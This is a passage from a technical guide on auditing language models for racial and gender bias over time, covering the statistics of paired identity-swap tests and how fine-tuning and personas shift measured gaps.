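When an audit adds a word such as "Black" to a sentence, a neutral word in the same position can serve as the placebo. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, tested this on questions where a model must choose the least biased answer. They inserted "White", "Black" or "standing" before the people mentioned and scored five models by F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. On average, "White" raised the score by 0.025 and "Black" by 0.102, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Adding a word therefore can't by itself explain the average effect of "Black". But in Qwen3-235B, "standing" raised the score by 0.022, more than either racial word did. Several neutral words would also be a better control than one, since "standing" may be more or less usual in that position than a racial label.

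For an audit based on names, the natural placebo is another name from the same group. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this placebo on four embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by similarity to a job advertisement. Changing the gender or race that a name suggested removed an average of 46% of the résumés from the top five. Replacing the name with another from the same group that was about as common in written text had nearly the same effect. In one model, mistral-embed, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five.

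Much of this instability evidently has little to do with race or gender, but the direction of the name change also matters. With mistral-embed, changing a male name to a female one removed 63% of the top five applicants, while the opposite change removed only 28%. Losing a place because of a name wrongs an applicant whether the cause is general instability or a preference for men, but a firm would fix the two problems differently.

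### One audit worked from its counts

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, for example, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the White-named candidate in A = 953 of 24,024 pairs and the Black-named candidate in B = 443, which gave the gap of 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could produce this gap. It uses only the discordant pairs, because a pair with two identical decisions favours nobody. If the names had no systematic effect, each of the 1,396 discordant pairs would be equally likely to favour either candidate, and about 698 would favour each. The test statistic is

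(A − B)² / (A + B) = 510² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

By chance alone, this value would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 186 is overwhelming evidence of a gap. Gao and colleagues subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, but the result still rounds to 186. Noise that flips answers equally often in each direction does not create a gap, but it adds discordant pairs, which makes a real gap harder to detect.

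To compare audits, the auditor also needs the standard error, which indicates how far the measured gap typically strays from the true one. Each pair contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the gap. The square of that number is 1 for a discordant pair and 0 for any other, so the average square equals the flip rate p. The variance is p minus the square of the gap, and here the squared gap is small enough to ignore. With n pairs,

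standard error ≈ √(p/n) = √(0.0581 / 24,024) = 0.0016, or about 0.16 percentage points.

Kübler and colleagues derive the same expression for two versions of a model that answer the same questions. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 1.8 to 2.4 points.

### Testing the change itself

Testing each audit separately for significance does not show whether the gap has changed between audits. Suppose an auditor runs 500 pairs each year. In the first year, 21 discordant pairs favour one group and 8 favour the other, so the gap is 2.6 points and McNemar's statistic is 5.8, which is significant. In the second year, the counts are 19 and 10, so the gap is 1.8 points and the statistic is 2.8, which is not significant. An auditor who compared only the two test results could report that the bias has gone, although the gap fell by only 0.8 points.

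The gap has fallen by only 0.8 points. If the errors in the two audits are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the change is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(29 + 29) / 500 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

The measured fall in the gap is about half a standard error, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −3.8 to +2.2 points, so the true gap may well have grown.

The opposite mistake, missing a real change, can happen in a large audit. If the gap of 2.12 points fell to 1.0 in a second audit with 24,024 pairs and the same flip rate, both results would be significant. Anyone who compared only whether each result was significant would miss a fall of about five standard errors. Facchini avoids both mistakes by fitting one regression to the answers from two dates and testing a term for how much each effect differs between the dates.

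### How many pairs a monitor needs

The standard error of the change also determines how large each audit must be. With n pairs per audit and a flip rate of p both times, it is √(2p/n). The test calls a change significant when it reaches 1.96 standard errors. If the true change were exactly that large, random error would put the measured change below the threshold about half the time. A true change of 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors raises the chance of detection to 80%. The smallest change δ that the monitor can reliably detect is therefore

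δ = (1.96 + 0.84) √(2p/n),

and solving for n gives

n = 2p (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ².

At the flip rate of 5.8% in the hiring example, each audit needs about 9,100 pairs to detect a change of one percentage point. The number rises in proportion to the flip rate, and detecting a change half as large takes four times as many pairs.

| Flip rate | Pairs per audit to detect a 1-point change | Pairs per audit to detect a 2-point change | Smallest change that 500 pairs can detect |
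|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,100 | 780 | 2.5 points |
| 5.8% | 9,100 | 2,300 | 4.3 points |
| 12% | 18,800 | 4,700 | 6.1 points |

An audit with 500 pairs can therefore easily miss the disappearance of a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent of one another and that the errors in the two audits are unrelated, as they would be if the auditor drew new pairs each time. Rescoring the same pairs usually does better, because the quirks of each case affect both audits and partly cancel. Let r be the correlation between a pair's difference (+1, 0 or −1) in the first audit and its difference in the second. The required number becomes

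n = 2p (1 − r)(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ².

If r is 0.5, the auditor needs about 4,550 pairs instead of 9,100. If most flips are random, r is close to zero and rescoring barely reduces the number of pairs needed. The auditor can estimate r in advance by running the first audit twice.

To benefit from rescoring, the auditor has to calculate the change in each pair's difference and then the standard error of those changes. In the ten invented applications in the first section, only application 7 changed between audits, from 0 to −1, so it accounts for the whole change in the gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends question-level differences for comparing two models. Kübler and colleagues used them to compare Llama-3.1-8B with a compressed version. The compressed version's accuracy was only 0.79 percentage points lower, but the question-level comparison left little doubt that the loss was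 real (p = 0.00002).

Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping items that are unlikely to flip, and nearly halved one large test this way. That saves money when the new model is a close copy of the old one. It is riskier when monitoring for change, because a fine-tuned model or a successor may start to discriminate in cases the old model always decided consistently. An auditor who drops such items should still test at least a random sample of them.

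### Showing that the gap has stayed put

A change that isn't significant may be one that the audit was too small to detect. To claim stability, the auditor needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the gap has moved by at least some margin m. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for a rise of m or more and one for a fall of m or more. The gap counts as stable if both tests reject, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −m and +m.

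With 500 new pairs per audit and a flip rate of 5.8%, that interval extends about 2.5 points on either side of the measured change. So even a measured change of exactly zero could not establish stability within two points. If the gap has not moved, an 80% chance of establishing stability requires about 2,500 pairs per audit for a two-point margin and 9,900 for a one-point margin.

Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests to check whether gaps were smaller than margins taken from FairFund-Bench's results. For hiring scores, the margin was 0.090 points. The 90% interval for the advantage of Black names had an upper limit of 0.084, so they could rule out an advantage as large as the margin. Taken alone, the 95% interval also excluded zero. An effect can be probably real and still smaller than the margin, so the margin should depend on how much unequal treatment the auditor will tolerate. For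 rankings, their first sample was too small to rule out a penalty as large as the margin. Adding 12,000 placements allowed them to rule it out, and they disclosed that they had decided to add these after seeing the first estimate. Anyone running a monitor should decide in advance when to collect more data.

The choice of margin can change the result. Facchini's tests on one model ruled out a change of 0.20 standard deviations in five of nine effects, but could not rule out a change of 0.10 in any of them.

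### Many groups and few names

An auditor who tests many groups will find changes by chance. With 36 independent tests at the 5% level and no real changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%. Repeating a test also raises the risk. One test repeated every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. The auditor orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which instead limits the expected share of false findings among those the auditor reports. Any correction makes real changes harder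 to detect. With nine groups, a Bonferroni correction requires about two-thirds more pairs for the same chance of detection.

Names create a less obvious problem. Suppose an auditor builds 9,100 pairs from only ten names per group, always matching the same two names. If a model responds oddly to one name, perhaps because a celebrity has it, that affects all 910 pairs that contain it. When m pairs share each name match and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the gap grows by a factor of

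1 + (m − 1)ρ.

A correlation of just 0.01 makes this factor about 10, so the 9,100 pairs carry as much information as about 900 independent ones. With 100 names per group, the same number of pairs would carry as much information as about 4,800 independent ones. Adding names therefore helps much more than adding cases under the same names.

Clustering by name accounts for this by treating all the answers for one name as a block. In a bootstrap, for example, the auditor repeatedly draws whole names at random, with all their answers, and sees how much the result varies. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations that can calculate clustered errors, these can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. That figure is for repeated answers to the same question, but the arithmetic is the same for repeated answers for one name.

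In one audit in Facchini's data, a model decided how much to invest in a start-up. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations over those with White American names, but a year later the advantage was zero. This change was significant after correction for nine tests when every answer was treated as independent (p < 0.001), but not after clustering on the study's 36 names, six for each group (p = 0.13). The first calculation describes the change only for these names, while clustering allows for the possibility that other French names would have given a different result. That possibility matters to a firm whose applicants have thousands of different names.

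Name effects that stay constant cancel out of the change when both audits use the same names. If the new model responds differently to individual names, those differences remain, so the auditor should also cluster the change by name. Gao and colleagues clustered by job advertisement instead, because each advertisement appeared in four pairs, and their 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points matches the one from the simple calculation. A quick way to check the influence of individual names is to recalculate the result with each name left out in turn. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this with 40 names, none of their main results moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

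### An alarm rule

The following rule applies to a gap in yes-or-no decisions. It assumes a flip rate of about 5.8%, one main comparison between two groups, and two percentage points as the smallest change that matters. Its thresholds do not account for rescoring or for clustering by name, so the auditor should recalculate them from the first audit's data.

1. Before the first audit, prepare 5,000 pairs with as many names as possible. Put half in a main set and half in a reserve set with different names. Run both sets and store the answers. Run the main set again within a few days, and once more with each name replaced by another from the same group.
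2. At each later audit, run the main set and its placebo version. Calculate the change in the gap with an interval clustered by name.
3. Record the gap as stable if the 90% interval lies between −2 and +2 points. With 2,500 pairs, this means a measured change of less than about 0.9 points.
4. Raise a provisional alarm if the 95% interval excludes zero, which takes a change of about 1.3 points, and the placebo shows no similar shift. Then run the reserve set. Confirm the alarm if its gap has moved in the same direction and a one-sided test is significant at the 5% level.
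5. Record any other result as inconclusive and run more pairs. If a larger audit meets the conditions for both stability and an alarm, the change is probably real but smaller than the auditor's margin.

The reserve set makes false alarms much rarer. If the gap has not changed, the main set raises a provisional alarm in 5% of audits and the reserve set confirms one in twenty of those, so one audit in 400 ends in a false alarm. However, using the reserve set also lowers the chance of catching a true two-point change from about 84% to 75%. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a search for the kinds of question on which models fail. Checking each finding on data held back from the search reduced false reports but made smaller real effects hard to confirm.

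Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on how often models change and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 model updates move the gap by two points and the rest leave it unchanged. Without the reserve set, the auditor catches about 84 of the changes and raises 45 false alarms. With it, the auditor catches about 75 and raises two or three false alarms. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) compares rules for investigating employers by the same two kinds of error, missed cases and false alarms. It estimates that, in one experiment, at least 85% of the jobs for which the employer contacted both White applicants and neither of the two Black applicants involved illegal discrimination. A hospital that uses a model for triage might reasonably investigate every provisional alarm, since a missed change could harm patients.

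If the auditor compares each audit only with the one before, a gap that grows by half a point each time may never raise an alarm, so the auditor should also compare each audit with the first. The auditor also needs a separate limit on the size of the gap, because a gap that was unacceptable from the start may never change. Finally, the auditor should track how far the flip rate exceeds the placebo's, because swapping identities can begin to change more decisions while the gap stays the same.

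The auditor can test the whole procedure before relying on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no drift. The auditor can do the same with the two early runs of the main set. The auditor can also alter stored answers to create a known change and check whether the rule detects it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in their triage rankings, they estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero.

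## Re-auditing after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model after an audit changes the weights that produced the audit's results. The new data often have nothing to do with race or gender, as when an insurer trains a model on claim letters or a software company trains one on its help pages. Fine-tuning on data with no harmful or discriminatory content, called benign fine-tuning, can still change how the model treats people, and the direction of the change is hard to predict. In the only study below that swapped identities both before and after fine-tuning, a fairness score rose in four of eight comparisons and fell in the other four.

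Many studies of fine-tuning count how often a model complies with harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime. Others use stereotype tests or compare outcomes for groups of different people, such as the men and women in a bank's loan records. Most don't measure whether a model treats like cases equally, so an identity-swap audit could produce different results. A model may become more willing to help a burglar and still give the same rating when only the name changes from Greg Baker to Jamal Jones. Loan approval rates for men and women may differ because their incomes do, even if the model treats like applicants equally. These studies give an auditor reasons to repeat the audit, but they can't replace it.

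### Forgotten safety training

Early concern about benign fine-tuning was that it could make models comply with more harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that a model can lose some of its safety training even when the customer's data are harmless. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends this finding to nine languages and to models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In some settings, the models complied with harmful requests four times as often after fine-tuning. The effect depended on the language of both the training data and the requests, so a check in English alone could miss it. An identity-swap audit may also miss changes if its cases are in English but the firm's applicants write in Spanish.

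Neither study measured whether the damage was greater for some groups than for others, but Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) did in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*. They trained Llama-2 7B on two tasks in succession and then tested it again on the first. One task taught safety, such as recognising toxic statements about 13 minority groups, and the other taught ordinary question answering, such as school science. Both tasks had the same number of examples, and they ran every experiment three times.

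The order of training strongly affected the results. One of the safety tasks was BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. In a typical question, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model must say which is good. Unless the text gives a reason to prefer one of them, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. After training on BBQ, Llama answered about 98% of such questions correctly, but a hundred steps of training on science questions then cut this to 55%. When the order was reversed, training on BBQ lowered accuracy on the science questions by only 1 percentage point. In all nine pairings of tasks that Ung and colleagues tried, later training reduced performance on the safety task more than on the ordinary task.

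Biased forgetting here means one group's loss of accuracy minus the average loss. The largest value was 10.1 points, for statements about Muslims, when the model learned to recognise toxic statements and was then trained on common-sense questions. Accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims in all three experiments that began with toxic statements. On BBQ, the worst-affected category lost only 2 to 5 points more than the average.

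Ung and colleagues trace the effect of task order to the shape of the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small. When training on the first task ends, the weights sit near the bottom of a valley. Suppose that later training moves them by Δ. The first task's loss then rises by approximately

½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ ρ‖Δ‖²,

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and ρ, its largest eigenvalue, measures how steeply the valley curves in its steepest direction. A model therefore forgets more when the valley is narrow or when later training moves the weights further. Two of the three safety tasks ended in much narrower valleys than the ordinary tasks, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, although the comparison covered only six tasks. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fits the second half of the explanation. A higher rate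 in the second task caused more forgetting of the first. The rate used for the first task had no consistent effect.

These losses may overstate what would happen to a commercial model. Ung and colleagues gave the pretrained version of Llama-2 brief safety training, far less than developers give released chat models. Lower accuracy on BBQ also does not necessarily mean a larger gap between identities, because a model that starts to guess will get more questions wrong about everybody and may not favour any group.

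### Comparisons between different people

The clearest claim that fine-tuning harms a particular group comes from a study of lending. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States to ten models, two of them fine-tuned for finance. One of these two, FinMA-7B-full, approved German men and women at rates that differed by 13 percentage points. Among applicants who deserved a loan according to the records, the difference was 16 points. Azime and colleagues conclude that models fine-tuned on financial data could amplify historical gender bias.

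Their own figures offer little support for this. Their baseline of random decisions produced differences of 15 and 38 points on the German records, both larger than FinMA's. With only about 200 German test records, chance alone can easily create a large difference. On the American records, FinMA showed no difference, while the general-purpose model Gemma-2-27b-it showed a 17-point difference among deserving applicants. Azime and colleagues also did not test the model FinMA's developers started from, so even a reliable gap in FinMA could have existed before the financial training.

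*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares language models with conventional machine learning, but its results also allow a before-and-after comparison. It uses three well-known datasets, which cover income from census records, criminal defendants, and credit card payments. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, without any examples, and later fine-tuned it on the full training data for each task. The table shows the difference between two groups, in percentage points, in how often the model predicted the favourable outcome. The last column averages four conventional models trained on the same kind of data with no correction for bias.

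| Prediction | Groups compared | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after | Conventional models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | sex | 26.2 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| High income | race | 21.3 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| No reoffending | sex | 23.6 | 22.4 | 28.4 |
| No reoffending | race | 60.8 | 43.2 | 28.7 |
| No missed payment | sex | 8.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| No missed payment | age | 1.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The difference shrank in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, it grew: GPT-4o-mini began with a smaller difference than the conventional models and ended close to theirs. In five of the six rows, fine-tuning moved the model towards the conventional result, whether that meant a rise or a fall. The most likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini learned the same patterns from the same records. The smaller changes in the table may be noise, since the figures from before fine-tuning are averages over three random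 splits of the data, while those from after come from one split.

None of this shows whether GPT-4o-mini treated like cases alike, since more men than women in the census records actually have high incomes. The result also depends on the sample. When Li and colleagues tested the untuned model on a census sample with equal numbers of men and women at each income level, the difference was 14.3 points. In a sample with natural proportions, it was 25.8. An auditor who compared a balanced sample from one year with a natural sample from the next would see a large change even if the model were the same.

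*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA add-ons with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. It found no consistent difference in fairness between the two methods, and the size of the add-on had little effect. Using LoRA is therefore not a reason for a firm to skip a re-audit.

The content of the training data had a clearer effect. Ding and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to translate from Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, into English. Models trained on balanced translations used "he" and "she" about equally often for stereotypical and unstereotypical roles, while those trained on stereotyped translations reproduced the stereotypes. In another experiment, they trained the models on 50,000 business reviews that gave no clear sign of the writer's gender, then had the models guess it. The guesses tended to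 be more evenly split between men and women than before training.

### The same patient with twelve identities

Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025), in *mFARM*, used true identity swaps. They took real cases from MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records, and wrote thirteen versions of each with the same medical details. Twelve each stated a different combination of race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and gender (male, female or intersex), and one stated neither. Four open-weight models, two of them adapted to biomedical text, then answered yes-or-no questions. In one task they decided whether an emergency patient needed immediate treatment, and in the other whether a patient should receive opioid painkillers.

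Adappanavar and colleagues tested each model on 1,020 emergency cases and 273 opioid cases, before and after fine-tuning it with LoRA on other cases from the same database. They used each model's probability of answering yes to calculate five measures of how identity affected the model, such as whether an identity consistently raised the probability or made it more variable. They combined these into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means no statistically significant difference on any measure.

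| Task | Model | Fairness before | Fairness after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | BioLlama | 0.847 | 0.883 | 49% | 74% |
| Emergency | Qwen | 0.690 | 0.628 | 63% | 74% |
| Emergency | Mistral | 0.916 | 0.675 | 51% | 73% |
| Emergency | BioMistral | 0.474 | 0.720 | 51% | 74% |
| Opioids | BioLlama | 0.674 | 0.672 | 51% | 85% |
| Opioids | Qwen | 0.669 | 0.772 | 73% | 87% |
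| Opioids | Mistral | 0.706 | 0.899 | 50% | 85% |
| Opioids | BioMistral | 0.795 | 0.670 | 74% | 87% |

Accuracy rose every time, and the average fairness score changed little, from 0.72 to 0.74. Some individual scores changed much more, in both directions, though Adappanavar and colleagues describe the changes in fairness as minor. On emergency cases, Mistral's score fell by 0.24 and BioMistral's rose by 0.25. (One of the paper's tables gives Mistral's first score as 0.716, but the combined score beside it is consistent only with 0.916.) The models did worse after fine-tuning in five of the eight comparisons on the measure closest to an ordinary gap, which tests for a consistent push towards yes or no.

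These scores do not translate into a gap or a flip rate. For that measure, the effect size in a comparison of two versions is

δ = (cases where the probability is higher − cases where it is lower) / all cases.

δ does not measure how much higher or lower the probability is. If calling a patient Black raised the chance of a yes by a tenth of a percentage point in every case, δ would take its maximum value of 1, though hardly any decisions would change. This may explain why BioMistral scored only 0.67 on opioids after fine-tuning, while a conventional score that compares rates of yes answers gave it 0.96.

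Several of the models were also unusual starting points because, before fine-tuning, they gave almost every patient the same answer. Their accuracy was therefore close to 50% on tests where half the correct answers were yes. Swapping a patient's identity rarely changes the answer of a model like this. A hospital would be unlikely to use such a model, and fine-tuning a more capable one may have a different effect.

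The score itself also seems unstable. Adappanavar and colleagues retested the original models after storing their weights with 4 bits per number instead of 16, a common way to save memory. The fairness score changed by 0.15 on average, slightly more than the 0.13 change from fine-tuning. An auditor who compared a 16-bit original with a 4-bit fine-tuned model could not tell whether fine-tuning or the 4-bit storage had changed the score.

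The studies disagree partly because they tested models on different kinds of task. The largest losses appeared on tasks unrelated to the new training, such as BBQ after training on science questions. Results were mixed or better when researchers tested the model on the task it had just learned, as Adappanavar and colleagues and Li and colleagues did. Ding and colleagues' neutral reviews are an exception, since bias fell on a task the models had not practised. Still, a firm that fine-tunes a model to handle insurance claims and also uses it to screen job applicants should repeat the hiring audit, even though the new data contain nothing about hiring.

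### Chance results and lost abilities

Two models fine-tuned in almost the same way can still differ. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprising variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. Their results concern safety tests, but nothing suggests that gaps between identities are more stable. A change in the gap after one training run may therefore reflect that run's settings or random choices more than the firm's data.

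Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that the choice of test also affects the result. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless data and sent each version 1,840 harmful requests from several collections. For four of the datasets, they could also check whether the model had learned its task. They compared the most accurate version for each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset with the original model, and harmful answers had become more common in 11 and less common in 5. For Llama-8B trained on school mathematics, one collection of requests showed a clear improvement in safety over the original model and another showed a decline.

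Some of the apparent harm was a loss of ability. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy rose from 78% to 87%, but its rate of harmful answers appeared to rise from 27% to 49%. The training had taught the model to reply with a single letter, and it often answered harmful requests the same way. The grading model, Llama Guard, labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter gives no help with a harmful request.

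A model that gives the same answer whatever the input is more likely to hide a problem in an identity-swap audit, because identical replies produce no flips. Ding and colleagues asked Llama-2 yes-or-no questions about the gender of reviewers. After full fine-tuning, the model answered yes for more than 99% of the reviews, and after LoRA it answered no for 99%. The preference did not change when the meanings of yes and no were reversed. Neither version's answers reflected a view about gender, but an auditor who took them literally would have concluded that the two methods produce opposite biases.

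The auditor should therefore check that the fine-tuned model can still do the audit's task before interpreting its gap. The audit can include some plainly strong and some plainly weak applications, and a model that gives them all the same answer fails the check. The share of readable answers and the overall share of yeses should also stay within limits the auditor set in advance. If the firm has deliberately trained the model to answer in a new format, the auditor should rewrite the audit in that format and run both the old and new models on it.

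### Three reasons a gap might move

If the model passes these checks but its gap has still changed, it may have forgotten part of its post-training, as Ung and colleagues' model forgot its safety training. The gap should then move towards that of the pretrained model, whatever the new data contain, and a higher learning rate should move it further. Karvonen and Marks found that post-trained models favoured Black applicants and women under realistic prompts. If post-training created that preference, forgetting would shrink the gap, which could look like an improvement, and more forgetting could reverse the preference.

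Alternatively, the model may have learned a new association from the data, as Ding and colleagues' translation models did. The gap should then follow the pattern in the data. If a bank's old files show that it refused loans to women more often than to similar men, the gap should move against women, mainly in loan cases. Such files would not be benign data, but a firm may not know what its files contain. Removing the association from the data should remove the change.

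Fine-tuning can also change how readily a model answers yes or how often it declines to answer, without changing its associations with any group. This can greatly change the gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a name lowers the log-odds of a yes by 0.4, both before and after fine-tuning. If the model approves 95% of applicants with the favoured name, it approves 92.7% of those with the other name, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. If fine-tuning lowers the first approval rate to 50%, the second falls to 40.1%, and the gap grows to 9.9 points. The name has the same effect on the log-odds as before, but many more applicants are now close enough to the threshold for the name to change the decision.

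An auditor who can see the model's probabilities can recognise this case because the difference in log-odds stays the same while the gap changes. If the cause is a change in refusals, the gap appears only in cases the old model declined to judge. Applicants are harmed either way, but the remedy differs. A firm could undo much of the change by adjusting the threshold for a yes, but that would not correct a new association.

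### Control runs

To find out which explanation is right, the auditor needs extra training runs for comparison. Each uses the same starting model, learning rate and number of steps as the firm's run.

| Model | Training data | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | none | the gap before fine-tuning, measured with today's software and precision |
| Neutral | examples of the same number, length and answer format, with no people in them | the effect of fine-tuning as such, including forgetting |
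| Shuffled | the firm's data with names and pronouns reassigned at random | the effect of the firm's data without its link between identity and outcome |
| Actual | the firm's data | the total change |

If the neutral model's gap has moved as far as the actual model's, the likely cause is forgetting or a shifted threshold. If the actual model's gap has moved but the neutral and shuffled models' gaps have not, the model has probably learned an association with names or pronouns. Indirect signs of identity, such as a women's college, remain in the shuffled data, and the model can learn from those too.

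The auditor should repeat each training run with several random seeds. A seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Let s be the standard deviation of the true gap between runs that differ only in their seed. If the auditor trains k models, tests each on n pairs with a flip rate of p, and compares their average gap with that of the untouched model, then

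standard error of the change ≈ √[(s² + p/n)/k + p/n].

With 2,500 pairs and a flip rate of 5.8%, p/n contributes a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points to each audit. Suppose, for illustration, that s is 1 point. With a single training run, the standard error of the change is 1.2 points, so a change of two points would not be significant. With five runs, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the same change would be significant. With only one run, the standard error could not fall below 1 point, however many pairs the auditor used.

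This calculation tests whether training with the firm's data and method changes the gap. A firm that has already chosen the model it will deploy can also ask the simpler question of whether that particular model's gap differs from the old model's. One training run is enough to answer this, and the ordinary standard error applies. The result no longer holds once the firm retrains, even on the same data.

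The extra runs need not be expensive. Li and colleagues paid an average of $8.32 for each task and fine-tuning method, and training took about an hour. At that price, five seeds for each of the three training datasets in the table would cost about $125. Training larger models or using longer documents would cost more.

### Keeping a fine-tuned model consistent

If later training tends to erase earlier lessons, a firm should correct bias after teaching the model its task. Ung and colleagues tested a version of this by adding a third stage of training that returned to the safety task. With only 5% of the original safety examples, a little over 100, the model's safety scores recovered almost completely, and it lost little accuracy on the ordinary task. The repair examples came from the same collection as the test, so the repair may work less well on new kinds of case. Putting safety last can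 also reduce accuracy on what the model learned earlier. When the model learned BBQ after one set of common-sense questions, its accuracy on those questions fell by 17 points.

A firm can also correct the training data before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested three methods of removing the links between a protected attribute and the rest of a record. On average, these cut the difference between groups in GPT-4o-mini's predictions by 41% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy fell by only 2%. But averages can mislead here too. One method reduced the difference between men and women in predicted income from 16.8 points to 1.7, but it also lowered accuracy from 87% to 79%. The model then correctly identified an average of 57% of the people in each income group, compared with 50% for a model that gives everyone the same prediction. Much of the improvement evidently came from predicting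 a low income for nearly everybody.

SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, restricts the fine-tuning itself. It compares a model's weights before and after the developer's post-training to find the directions in which post-training moved them. Where a LoRA update departs too far from these directions, SafeLoRA replaces it with the part that lies along them. With Llama-8B trained on multiple-choice science questions, the safest version gave harmful answers to 1.8% of requests, compared with 6.5% after ordinary LoRA, and its accuracy was 83% instead of 86%. But with Qwen-8B trained on harder science questions, both safety and accuracy got worse. The tests covered only harmful requests, and if post-training also produced a gap between identities, preserving its effects will preserve that gap.

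Another option is to train directly for the norm. The firm puts both versions of each pair in the training data with the same correct answer, or it adds a penalty whenever the model's answers to them differ. In the notation of the first section, the model then minimises

task loss + λ · D[P(y | x, a), P(y | x, b)],

where D measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence does, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Adappanavar and colleagues plan to use a modified version of their fairness score in a similar way. The penalty has to leave out cases where identity is relevant. If λ is too large, the model can satisfy the penalty by giving everyone the same answer. The auditor also has to keep the audit's names and cases out of the training data. Otherwise a good result may show only that the model has learned those pairs.

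Correcting bias against one group can harm others, an effect known as bias spillover. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families to avoid gender bias, using 3,847 gender questions from BBQ and Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. They then tested the models on all nine BBQ categories, including age, religion and disability. Overall accuracy improved in most categories. But on questions with too little information to justify an answer about anyone, all three models became less accurate about physical appearance (p < 0.001), and accuracy also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

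The training method may have contributed to this. Half of the training pairs taught the models to prefer an answer such as "not answerable" to naming a person. Another quarter taught them to name a person, because the text in those questions identified the right one. The models may have applied this second lesson to questions about unfamiliar groups where the text did not identify the right person. The damage did not show in the overall scores, and a re-audit that tested only gender would also miss it. After correcting a gap between men and women, an auditor should rerun the pairs for every other group in the original audit and report the cases with little information separately.

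## Re-auditing under personas and system prompts

A firm can change how a model behaves without changing its weights, by giving it a new system prompt or persona. In the notation of the first section, the norm for a deployed model is

P(y | x, a, s) = P(y | x, b, s) for every possible answer y,

where s is the system prompt. A model can meet this condition under one prompt and break it under another, so a released model has as many audit results as it has deployments.

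A persona can greatly change an audit's result. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave a small Llama model 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website and asked it which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview for each job. Without a persona, the model chose the woman in 41% of the cases where it chose anyone. The researchers then gave it personas based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The woman's share rose to 95% when the persona was very open to new experience and fell to 11% when it was disagreeable.

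Those figures exaggerate the difference an applicant would face, because a forced choice between two people turns a slight preference into a complete one. The disagreeable persona also refused to choose for 64% of the advertisements, often saying that choosing by gender would be discriminatory. Across all advertisements, it picked the man for 32% and the woman for 4%, a difference of 28 percentage points instead of 78. The order of the candidates may matter too. Reversing it hardly affected Llama's choices without a persona, but it raised the share of women chosen by another model, Ministral, from 1% to almost 100%. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi apparently did not reverse the order under the personas, since their total number of queries is too small to include both orders.

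### The persona and the person judged

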